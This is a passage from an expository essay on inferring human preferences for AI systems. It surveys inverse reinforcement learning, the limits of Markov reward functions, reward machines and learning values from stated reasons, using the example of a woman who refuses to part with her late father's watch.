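Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a method of turning rewards into actions a planner. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy if the planner, given those rewards, would produce that policy. Besides the explanations we have considered, Ana's refusals fit all of these:

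- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- She wants nothing at all, and her planner makes her keep the watch whatever the rewards are.

The last planner would produce the same behaviour with any reward function, so every reward function is compatible with everything Ana does. More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every state. They also show that, without any assumption about the planner, a machine acting on her behalf could do at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

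The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and rewards, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that explains the policy. Only a little extra code is needed to run the planner on the rewards and get the policy itself.
2. Only a little more is needed to turn the policy into any of the three strange explanations above.
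3. So each strange explanation is either among the simplest or very close to them.

For similar reasons, simplicity can't distinguish what Ana wants from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of all her rewards and have the planner reverse them back, her behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would recognise as correct is much more complex than the strange ones. A realistic planner would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if they are wrong, the correct explanation would at best be as simple as the strange ones.

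The result depends on how one measures simplicity. In a contrived programming language, the correct explanation could have the shortest program. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, introducing Stuart Armstrong's blog post about the result, noted that the post's proof is specific to this measure of complexity. He thought it suggestive, but not proof, that the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models would also fail.

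### Alice's poker hand

The strange explanations are hard to take seriously, so Armstrong and Mindermann add an ordinary one. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands.

She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. If q is the probability she gives to winning and m is how much she prefers winning to losing, her call shows only that

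(q − ½) · m > 0.

As with the tins of tuna and anchovies, the two factors must have the same sign, but either sign will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining Alice's internal reasoning. They write two short programs she might be following, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read her program would know what she wanted, if the labels in it meant what they seemed to mean. They concede that we could usually find out about a real Alice by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew Bob's hand, but add that we already make many assumptions about people when we interpret such evidence.

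Ana's refusal is similarly ambiguous. Suppose having the watch is really worth 4 to her in total and the $500 is worth 5, but she weighs anything she has to give up at five times its value. She then compares 20 with 5 and refuses, exactly as she would if the watch were worth 20 to her and she made no mistake. The assistant should protect the watch if it is really worth 20 to her, but if she is overweighting the loss, it should help her overcome that bias and take the money. Adams and the economist who counted her refusal as a $500 error disagreed about whether her attachment belongs in the reward function or in the planner.

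### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Readers of Armstrong's post objected that we have plenty of natural assumptions to choose from. One said that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than to stab himself, and he thought this was enough to reject the theory that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Another suggested requiring that the planner score well on the reward function, or at least much better than chance.

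Armstrong agreed that such assumptions exclude many absurd explanations, and said he wanted to make IRL work. But he thought a great many wrong explanations would remain, and that nobody had stated the necessary assumptions in enough detail. He and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone.

Researchers have made some progress by making narrower assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. They also describe an attempt to learn the planner by starting from noisy rationality and adjusting it to fit the person's behaviour.

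These methods give good reason to reject the idea that Ana might want nothing or always do the opposite of what she wants. They are less help in deciding between loyalty and an exaggerated dislike of losses, since both explanations make her mostly sensible. A psychologist might object that a factor of five is far too large for a dislike of losses, but that objection relies on knowledge about people in general, not on Ana's record. If the factor were smaller, the observer would need some view about when attachment to an object is a mistake rather than a value.

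### Beliefs and attention

Alice's case also shows why IRL researchers need to know what people believe. Shaping is the only ambiguity when the observer knows the transition probabilities the person has in mind. If the observer doesn't know them, the example with ten states and three actions has 270 more unknowns, because each of the 30 state-action pairs has nine independent probabilities.

Researchers usually assume either that people's beliefs are accurate or that the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers took the second approach, assuming that a server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, they could then infer how servers believed the direction of a serve affects their chances.

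Neither assumption is safe for Ana's watch. We don't know her rewards in advance, and if her brother secretly sold the original years ago, her beliefs about what she is keeping are false. Joint inference works best when either the rewards or the beliefs are nearly known already, as in a tennis match.

People may also fail to notice a difference they would care about. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies comparisons in which someone chooses the better of two options, such as two answers from a chatbot. The standard model is noisy rationality with two actions, so a nearly even split implies that the options are almost equally good. Xing replaces it with

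log-odds = η + β · Δ.

Here Δ is how much better one option would seem after full consideration, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η covers habits and defaults, such as favouring the first option on the page. An even split may mean that Δ is small, or that Δ is large but β is close to zero.

Suppose Ana is choosing between two repairers whose leaflets look alike, and only the small print reveals that one replaces the old parts. Over many similar choices, she might pick each about half the time. An observer using the standard model would conclude that she doesn't care about the original parts, even if she does. This error seems especially likely for symbolic desires that depend on an object's history.

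Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the three terms, because for any reward function and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the data. Even when there are no defaults and the majority chooses the better option in every pair, the standard model can get the ranking wrong. In a version of Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because they find that difference easy to see. The best-fitting scores put B above A because B's large margin over C raises its score.

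Xing found cycles in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The cycles were larger than chance would produce, and no single set of scores can represent them. Uneven attention would cause such cycles, but so would voters judging different pairs by different standards.

### Could the same method separate symbolic from material motives?

Villin and Dimitrakakis tackle a similar problem for altruism. In a group of two, they assume that agent i acts to maximise

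rᵢ + λᵢ · rⱼ,

where rᵢ is the reward i gets for herself, rⱼ is the other agent's, and λᵢ is her level of altruism. A selfish agent has a λ of 0, a spiteful one has a negative λ, and one who cares equally about both has a λ of 1.

If a cook keeps passing finished dishes to a colleague who loves delivering them, she may enjoy passing dishes or want to please him. But if she stops when she works with someone who doesn't care about deliveries, she was probably doing it to please the first colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups that create different enough circumstances, an observer can determine everyone's altruism exactly, and their own rewards up to a constant. A wrong value of λ, the agent's altruism, would require compensating errors in the rewards, and the same errors would not fit both groups.

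They tested the idea on simulated agents, including three cooks who worked in a kitchen two at a time. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, their best method's error in estimating altruism fell from 0.076 when it saw one pair to 0.008 when it saw the same amount of behaviour from all three pairs. Its error for the cooks' own rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016. All the cooks were selfish or slightly spiteful, but the researchers could still use the results to create a helpful partner for them. With a rival method, partners designed to be more altruistic did not help the cooks more, and sometimes helped them less.

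Extra groups made less difference to another of their methods. In a test with random games, its error for altruism was 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. The simulated agents obeyed the formula exactly. They also knew each other's rewards and were equally altruistic towards everyone, which is not true of the people in most kitchens.

We could try the same design on symbols, using settings in place of groups. Suppose the reward for keeping the watch is m + w · y, where m covers comfort and resale value, y is what keeping it stands for, and w is the weight Ana gives to symbols. The observer would need settings in which y changes but m stays the same, as with the receipt proving that the watch was never her father's. If the receipt reduces the gap between keeping and swapping from 15 to 3, the symbol contributed 12. If the gap is 7 for an otherwise similar watch that her father owned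 but never wore, the symbol contributes 4, a third as much. With enough such settings, an observer could estimate how much of Ana's behaviour depends on symbols, and how their strength varies, without raising any offers.

But he could not separate w from y, any more than he could when Ruth cooperated. The method works for altruism because the other cook also acts, which helps to reveal his rewards. Nothing comparable reveals what the watch stands for. Failing to separate w from y matters for predicting how Ana will treat other symbols, though not for predicting what she will do with the watch.

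The estimate of 12 also assumes that the receipt changes only what the watch symbolises. The receipt might upset Ana so much that she no longer likes wearing the watch, and the 12 would then include her disappointment. Villin and Dimitrakakis similarly assume that each agent's altruism and personal rewards stay the same from group to group.

Finally, an observer can see which cooks are in the kitchen, but he has to guess which settings change what the watch stands for.

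## What a reward function over states can express

Suppose Ana has told an observer exactly what she wants, so he doesn't have to infer it. He still has to write it down as a reward function. Researchers usually work with Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. But the meaning of an act often depends on what came before. For example, selling a watch breaks a promise only if the seller had promised to keep it.

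Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising a sum of rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. If this held for Markov rewards, the observer could always write down a reward function that captures Ana's desires.

### One candle and one record

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. Alice's task can take three forms:

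- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must do better than every policy outside it.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some policies above others and may leave some unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of states and actions. She might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that, a nearer goal in under twenty.

They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example with two states and two actions, Bob must take a different action in each state.

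Ana might want something similar. Every year she marks her father's birthday and the anniversary of his death by lighting a candle or playing his favourite record. She wants to do one of each, in either order. Suppose the state records only the date. Let c₁ and r₁ be the values of the candle and the record on the birthday, and c₂ and r₂ their values on the anniversary, after any discounting. The two policies she likes are worth c₁ + r₂ and r₁ + c₂, and the two she dislikes are worth c₁ + c₂ and r₁ + r₂. Both pairs add up to c₁ + c₂ + r₁ + r₂, so the policies she likes can't both be worth more than the ones she dislikes.

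Abel and colleagues also mention the task of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Traditions often work like this. A family may not mind whether it eats goose or carp at Christmas, as long as it eats what it ate last year.

Alice can find out whether a reward function exists for her task. For a set of acceptable policies, the method is as follows:

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy would visit each state, counting later visits for less.
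2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Search for rewards that make all the acceptable policies equally good and each of these near misses worse, by as wide a margin as possible.
4. If the widest possible margin is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that none exist.

A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the third step is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. For Ana's two days, the widest margin would be zero.

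Abel and colleagues ran this test on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, they found some tasks that no Markov reward could express. Such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. This could matter for symbolic desires, such as the desire to honour someone, because very different acts can satisfy them.

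What a reward function over states can express depends on what we mean by expressing a desire. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. For example, the reward could give 1 only to the actions a person takes. But if Ana lit the candle first and played the record second, this reward would make her seem to dislike the opposite order.

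Skalse and Abate therefore ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because a machine often can't find the best policy and so needs a way to compare the others. By this standard, a Markov reward can combine several aims only by adding them up with weights. Except in special cases, it can't put loyalty first and use money only to break ties. So it can't represent the Ana who would refuse any gamble that risked the watch for $10.

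### The axiom that a promise violates

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. These preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called Temporal γ-Indifference. The theorem, which they have also formalised in the proof language Lean, states that all five hold if and only if there are rewards r and discounts γ such that

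u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The fifth axiom requires that adding the same experience t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1. The difference can shrink or disappear, but it can't change sign.

A promise can make γ negative. Suppose Ana cares about the watch only because she promised her brother not to sell it. Without the promise, the utility of selling the watch would be 8 and the utility of keeping it would be 5. After the promise, the utility of selling it is −2 and the utility of keeping it is still 5. The promise changes the advantage of selling from 3 to −7, so γ(promise) would have to be −7/3. No Markov reward over "promise", "sell" and "keep" can represent these preferences, although there is nothing odd about them.

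Bowling and colleagues show that the task of taking each action in exactly one state violates the same axiom. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Similarly, Ana might want to be someone who would keep the watch even if she were starving, which she never will be. Bowling and colleagues assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce, and two policies that differ only in a state that is never reached produce the same history. This assumption rules out both desires before any axiom applies. It is reasonable for studying goals to pursue, but it means that their theorem doesn't cover everything a person might want.

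### Giving the state a memory

The obvious remedy is to put the relevant history into the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should get a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If the state includes unfilled requests, the reward is Markov again. In Ana's case, the only extra fact the state needs on the anniversary is what she did on the birthday.

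Her watch may need several:

| What matters to Ana | What the state must record |
|---|---|
| Her father wore the watch | Who has owned and worn it, including before she had it |
| She promised her brother to keep it | Whether she promised, and whether he has released her |
| She leaves it in a drawer on the anniversary of the quarrel | The date |
| Refusing a large sum shows devotion | The offers she has turned down |

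The last row resembles what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, in which success depends partly on what the agent could have done. One example is always being able to return to the starting point. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards usually can't express such tasks. If the state includes the dealer's current offer, a reward can depend on that offer, but fully describing what Ana gave up might require including every alternative she had.

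A reward machine adds only as much memory as the reward requires. It has a finite number of nodes, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives rewards that depend on the current node. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as a way to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one. Ana's promise requires two nodes, "free" and "bound". Promising moves her from free to bound, and her brother can move her back by releasing her. Selling the watch gives a reward of 8 at the free node and −2 at the bound node.

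A reward machine with finitely many nodes can count only up to a fixed limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) proposes a richer kind of reward machine, with built-in memory, for tasks that involve counting. Representing Ana's desire would require a machine of this kind if she felt bound to return every visit her brother made, however many she owed him.

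Linear temporal logic is another option. Its formulas use words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and each formula is true or false of a whole trajectory. We could write "always, if Ana promises, she never sells the watch afterwards". *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which a policy's score is the probability that the formula comes true. This score captures the promise but not how much Ana would give up to keep it. It also treats breaking the promise after a day the same as breaking it after fifty years.

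Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. Reward machines and temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. Some of the 17 can express far more, but the researchers suspect that none of those is practical to optimise in general.

The most generous option is to give a utility to every whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that the four original axioms are then enough, because we can define the reward for an experience t after a history h as the utility it adds:

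r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h).

A reward function over whole histories can represent Ana's promise, her two days and her family's Christmas dinner. But thirty choices between two acts produce more than a billion possible histories. Abel and colleagues doubt that such a reward function is a reasonable target for learning, partly because there are so many histories.

It also matters whose observations the history records. If Ana's brother secretly replaced the watch with a perfect copy, a utility function over her own observations would have to value the copy the same as the original. Bowling and colleagues allow for histories recorded by an observer who sees more than the agent does. Such a history could include the brother's deception or how her father died. A utility function over such histories could represent her desire for his death to have been painless.

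### More memory, more explanations

Enlarging the state lets us represent more desires, but makes it harder to tell which of them Ana has. In the earlier example with ten states and three actions, potential shaping left the observer needing ten more numbers, beyond what behaviour showed him, to determine the rewards. If he adds one yes-or-no fact to the state, such as whether Ana made a promise, there are 20 states and he needs 20 more numbers. Also adding whether her father wore the watch raises both figures to 40.

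If both facts were true throughout the period he observed, he has seen Ana's choices in only a quarter of those states. Every reward function that fitted her choices before still fits, since its rewards need not depend on the new facts. Other functions now fit too, including some under which Ana refuses because of the promise, her father, or both.

Behaviour can still reveal some of what a person's reward depends on. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to infer a reward machine from someone's behaviour after different sequences of events. If two sequences lead to different behaviour in the same state, they must lead to different nodes. So if Ana would sell the watch before promising and refuses afterwards, the inferred machine must have at least two nodes. The method searches for the smallest machine that fits the behaviour.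 With ten states and at most two nodes, it needs to consider sequences of at most 10 · 2² = 40 steps.

The method guarantees only that the machine it finds produces the same behaviour as the true one. In one test, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. Success earned a reward of 1 forever, while passing through the forbidden arrangement earned 0.2 and then nothing. Either way, the robot's later moves didn't affect its reward, so it moved at random. The researchers found more than 1,000 machines that fitted this behaviour when they allowed four nodes, as in the true machine, but only one when they allowed three, apart from differences in how the nodes were named. The three-node machine has no separate nodes for success and failure.

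Once the watch is gone, Ana may do nothing more about it, whether she gave it to the nephew her father had in mind or left it on a train. Her later behaviour would then not show which happened, and an observer who prefers the simplest model of that behaviour would treat the two outcomes as the same.

These researchers had to specify in advance which events might matter. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, removed that requirement by having the learner infer the events from the states. This is useful if a designer hasn't thought to include promises. But the learner gives each state a single label, so if having the original watch and having the copy count as the same state, it can't label them differently. It can use the order in which states occurred, but its record may begin years after Ana's father last wore the watch.

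A more expressive reward function also doesn't necessarily preserve the content of a desire. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest treating rewards as a language whose meaning is a ranking of policies. On this view, two reward functions that rank policies alike mean the same thing. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" are roughly the same goal in different words. By the same standard, the daughter who takes comfort in the watch and the daughter who would feel like a traitor if she sold it have roughly the same goal, as long as potential shaping turns one reward function into the other. Abel and Ho are describing goals, which they distinguish from desires partly because desires may not affect behaviour. Their account may suit goals well, but it leaves out the difference between the two daughters.

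### Two watches, or loyalty and betrayal

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

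Freedman and colleagues use the term "choice-set misspecification" for inferring a person's rewards from a choice while assuming the wrong set of available options. They simulated a person who demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot that inferred the person's rewards from the route, sometimes assuming the wrong set of possible routes. They measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on that inference instead of the one it would have drawn from the correct set.

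The effect depended on the kind of mistake. When the robot's set contained all the person's options plus some extra ones, and the best route was in both sets, the mistake helped slightly on average. The worst results, with an average loss of 2.06, came when the best route was only in the robot's set and each set contained routes missing from the other. The average loss was 0.23 when the best route was only in the robot's set but that set contained all the person's options. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice was the worst route in the robot's set, and the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

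Ana's case illustrates how the same mistake might arise with symbolic desires, which Freedman and colleagues did not study. Suppose that a learner describes watches only by their physical features. It models Ana as choosing between keeping her watch and having the same watch plus $500. Ana believes that she is choosing between staying loyal to her father by keeping his watch and betraying him by taking the replica and $500. The learner's set therefore omits the betrayal and includes an option Ana doesn't have, her father's watch with the money, which would be the best of all. When she keeps the watch, she chooses the worst option in the learner's set, so this is the kind of case in which a learner can infer the opposite of the truth.

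For example, suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to $500 being worth 1 or −1 to Ana, and models her as noisily rational. It predicts that she will refuse the offer 27% of the time if she likes money and 73% of the time if she dislikes it. After three refusals, it assigns about 95% probability to her disliking money. If its designers have ruled out that possibility, it may instead infer that she chooses almost at random.

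Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous set of options, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That would help with the peanuts, but in Ana's case, adding more watches would not let the learner distinguish her father's from a copy, because it needs a better description of the two options it already has.

### When the meaning changes

Even a good description can become outdated, because the meaning of many acts depends on convention. White clothes at a funeral signify mourning in some places and might cause offence in others. A reward function can allow for this if the state includes the place, but customs within one place also change over time.

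Suppose that Ana's relatives have always kept the belongings of their dead and see giving them away as a kind of forgetting. Over ten years, they come to believe that these things should be used and that leaving them in a drawer is neglect. Ana gives her late father's watch to her nephew, who wears it every day. The watch is the same, and she still wants to be loyal to her father. But a reward function that assigns 10 to keeping the watch and 0 to giving it away was right before the family's view changed and is wrong now. A learner using it would infer that she had stopped caring.

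The designers could add the custom to the state. But unlike the date, a custom depends on what many people expect and how they would interpret an act, so observing Ana and her watch isn't enough.

If the learner does track the custom, the change could provide useful evidence. If Ana parts with the watch just when keeping it no longer stands for loyalty, this suggests that she valued that meaning more than the watch itself. But she may only be following her relatives, as some of Tyran's voters seemed to follow the majority.

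Alternatively, the designers could reward loyalty itself, whatever form it takes. That reward would stay correct as the custom changed, but the learner would need a way to tell which acts are loyal. Ana's past choices are a poor guide, because she made them under the old custom. Rewards for honesty and other evaluative concepts would also require the learner to tell which acts qualify.

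## Learning desires from reasons, words and feelings

Ana's brother could tell her assistant which repairer to choose for the watch. He learned this from knowing what else she cares about, often hearing her talk about their father, and sitting next to her at the funeral, rather than from studying her past repairs. Researchers have proposed ways for a machine to use similar evidence, and some of that evidence bears on desires Ana could never act on.

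### Inferring one value from another

De Font-Reaulx argues that people care about far more than they can show in action, so a machine has to infer many of their values from their other values. For example, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, even if we know nothing about how the cousin has behaved around scorpions, because we assume that the cousin values health and we know that scorpions sting. A music service can predict someone's tastes from those of similar listeners, but de Font-Reaulx doubts that this method would work for outcomes that are very personal or have never happened before.

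The proposed formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes that o affects. The impact of o on another outcome x is the difference o makes to the expected value of x. After some rearranging, this is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

Suppose Miriam values getting through the winter without flu at 100 more than catching it. She thinks her chance of avoiding it is 0.96 if she gets vaccinated and 0.90 if she doesn't, so the vaccination has an impact of 100 · 0.06 = 6. If the sore arm has a value of −2, being vaccinated is worth −2 + 6 = 4 to her, so she gets vaccinated. If she were already immune enough to have a 0.96 chance either way, the impact would be zero and she wouldn't get vaccinated.

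An IRL system that watched Miriam might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and it would then have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu. An observer who uses the formula can infer this desire from her choice. If she accepts a cost of 2 to improve her chances of avoiding flu by 0.06, avoiding it must be worth more than 2/0.06, or about 33, to her. An air filter that improved her chances by 0.03 would therefore be worth more than 1 to her, even if she has never bought a filter. As with the tins of tuna, the observer has to know what she believes, here about how well the vaccine works.

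### Causes and symbols

De Font-Reaulx intends the links between outcomes to be causal, and refines the formula in two ways to ensure this. The first uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which treats o as if someone had brought it about from outside, so that o is no evidence of its own causes. Even if Ana took keeping the watch as a sign that her father forgave her, keeping it would not affect whether he did. The second replaces the probability of x given o with the probability that x would happen if o did.

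If the formula counts only causal links, it has to include Ana's loyalty in r(keep), as though she valued keeping the watch for its own sake. The IRL system made the same mistake about Miriam. But the second refinement by itself allows some symbolic links. If Ana kept the watch, she would be acting loyally, and if she sold it, she wouldn't. Keeping the watch is itself the loyal act, not a cause of it. Suppose acting loyally is worth $10,000 to her and the comfort of wearing the watch is worth $600. Keeping it is then worth 600 + 10,000 · (1 − 0) = $10,600, and the formula shows that most of this value comes from acting loyally.

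This works for symbols that are instances of what they stand for, but not for metaphors. Nozick's hand-washer may know perfectly well that he would still be guilty after washing, so the impact of washing on his guilt is zero. We could cover his case by adding a third term,

Σ s(o, m) · V(m),

where m is something that o symbolises and s is the share of m's value that passes to o. But it is harder to find out s than to find out Miriam's probabilities. She probably got those from her doctor, whereas nobody can look up how much of the value of being free of guilt passes to a basin of water. The hand-washer's choices depend only on the product of s and V(m), as Ruth's did. The extra term would still be useful for prediction. An observer who knew how much Ana values loyalty to her father could guess that she would also care about his letters and his grave.

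An observer can also infer some non-behavioural desires from a person's other values. Suppose that in the last year of her father's life, Ana paid $3,000 for a nurse who she thought would raise his chance of a comfortable month from 0.6 to 0.8. A comfortable month must have been worth at least 3,000/0.2 = $15,000 to her. An observer can infer that she also wants his last hours to have been comfortable, though no choice of hers can affect them now. How much she wants this is uncertain, because a few hours are much shorter than a month and people may mind past pain less than future pain.

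The inference succeeds because this desire resembles one she could act on. It would fail for a whimsical desire that the person's other desires can't explain.

### Building preferences from concepts

An assistant that knows Ana wants to be loyal to her father still has to work out which repair would be loyal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give concepts like this a central place in their account of choice. They call preference a "thin" concept, because it records only that one option is better than another. Beauty and health are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing as well as praising it. On their account, people construct preferences from such concepts in three stages:

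1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options by each concept separately.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these judgements against each other, as far as she can, and arrives at a ranking for the situation she is in.
3. **Decide.** She chooses an act that fits the ranking.

Ana might judge the $400 repair more loyal and the $80 repair thriftier, and choose the $400 repair because she puts loyalty first. If two repairers both promised to keep the old parts, she would choose the cheaper one. The second stage allows for this strict priority, which Markov rewards usually can't represent. It also allows for gaps in the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who may be unable to rank staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty against moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

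The first two stages could also apply to things that nobody can choose. Ana can judge one death gentler than another and rank them accordingly, even though her ranking never reaches the third stage. But a learner that works backwards from her decisions will miss any judgement that didn't affect them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may contain too little information about people's concepts. They suggest including large language models, which have learned from human writing how people use evaluative words, in a more structured model of how people decide.

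This would help an observer who hadn't thought to ask about the watch's history. A language model could suggest loyalty to a dead parent as a motive as soon as it was told that the watch had been her father's. It would be less reliable about what loyalty requires in her family, whose customs may differ from those in most of its training texts.

### Learning values from reasons

Few alignment researchers have described values in such detail. Smart and colleagues, whose review found that most alignment papers leave "values" undefined, classified 66% of the papers as giving thin descriptions of values and only 3% as giving thick ones. Pairs of annotators agreed on this classification only about 53% of the time, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

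Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. Each value has its own reward function, and an agent's overall reward is a weighted sum of these. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. For Ana, the method might learn one function that scores acts for loyalty and another that scores them for thrift, which would preserve more of the content of her desires than a single score does. But someone has to supply the list of values first. The weights are also harder to learn when values are correlated. If all of Ana's loyal acts had been expensive, for instance, it might be hard to distinguish loyalty from a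 taste for spending.

Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) describes a chatbot user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely asked what this meant, and an annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator explained in writing that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. From the choice alone, we might have guessed that the annotator liked the longer reply's extra detail.

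Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such reasons into general principles, grouped similar ones together, and kept those that best predicted people's choices. They added principles drawn from people's general statements about how AI should behave. In a survey, 41 of 51 people preferred the new list of ten principles to a list learned from choices alone. Half of the new list came from the general statements, so the survey doesn't show that the reasons improved it. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they didn't prefer those from the new list, and rated them slightly lower for fairness.

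Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the general statements but in 0.7% of the reasons people gave for preferring one reply to another. For safety, the figures were 10.7% and 2.5%. The statements and the reasons came from different datasets, which may account for some of the gap. But Bell and colleagues point out that a principle the chatbot already follows will rarely come up when people compare its replies. Similarly, Ana has never had to stop anyone from melting down the watch, but she might well mention melting it down if her assistant asked what it must never do.

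*From Weights to Words* (2026) reports two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449, in which people could give feedback on their preferences in ordinary language. The feedback could improve predictions of people's choices, and it consistently made them more likely to endorse the preferences the system had inferred. Endorsement is some evidence that a description is right, but people may also endorse one because it flatters them. Ana might prefer "you are loyal to your father" to "you hate giving things up", even if the second were more accurate.

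### Asking about things nobody can change

Ana didn't choose how her father died, so she can't give a reason for choosing it. But she can say what she hopes, and a machine may be able to learn from that, depending on how it interprets her words.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose interpreting all kinds of feedback to a robot as choices. If someone switches the robot off, for example, she has chosen to have it stop rather than carry on. The probability that she gives feedback c is proportional to

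exp(β · r(ψ(c))).

Here ψ(c) is the robot behaviour the feedback corresponds to, r is the person's reward for that behaviour, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. The instruction "Avoid the rug" corresponds to every route that stays off the rug, and the model uses the average reward of those routes.

This loses the content of Ana's symbolic desire. "Restore the old parts" and "Restore the old parts, because my father wore them" correspond to the same robot behaviour, so the model treats them alike. It can learn even less from what she says about the past. "I hope he died without pain" and "I don't mind how he died" are both compatible with everything the robot might do, so they correspond to the same set of behaviours and have the same average reward. The model therefore assigns each statement a probability of 1/2, whatever she wants, and learns nothing from which one she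 says.

We could change the model so that rewards apply to whole histories of the world, and a remark about what someone hopes happened corresponds to the histories in which it did. Suppose β is 1 and her father's death being painless adds 3 to Ana's reward. She would then say she hopes it was painless, rather than painful, about 95% of the time, so her remark would be evidence of what she wants. But the model would treat her as if she could make his death painless by saying she hopes it was.

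It is simpler to ask Ana which of two pieces of news she would rather hear. If she thinks there is an even chance that her father forgave her, news that he did is worth v/2 to her, where v is the value she puts on his forgiveness. Suppose she would prefer this news to hearing that she has won $6,000, but would rather hear that she has won $15,000. Then v is between $12,000 and $30,000. If putting a price on forgiveness offends her, the questioner could compare it with other good news, such as that her brother's medical test is clear.

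Stuart Armstrong has proposed a more ambitious use of such comparisons. After showing with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, he looked for preferences in people's mental models. He starts with "partial preferences", which compare two situations that differ in only one respect. Someone may wish to be rich rather than poor, for example, without having ranked every possible life. Ana's wish that her father died without pain rather than in pain is a partial preference, whether or not she can act on it.

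Armstrong would elicit partial preferences with short hypothetical questions, weight them by strength, extend them to new situations, and combine them into a single utility function. People's preferences about their own preferences would adjust the weights. If Ana wished she cared less about money, for example, her preferences about money would count for less.

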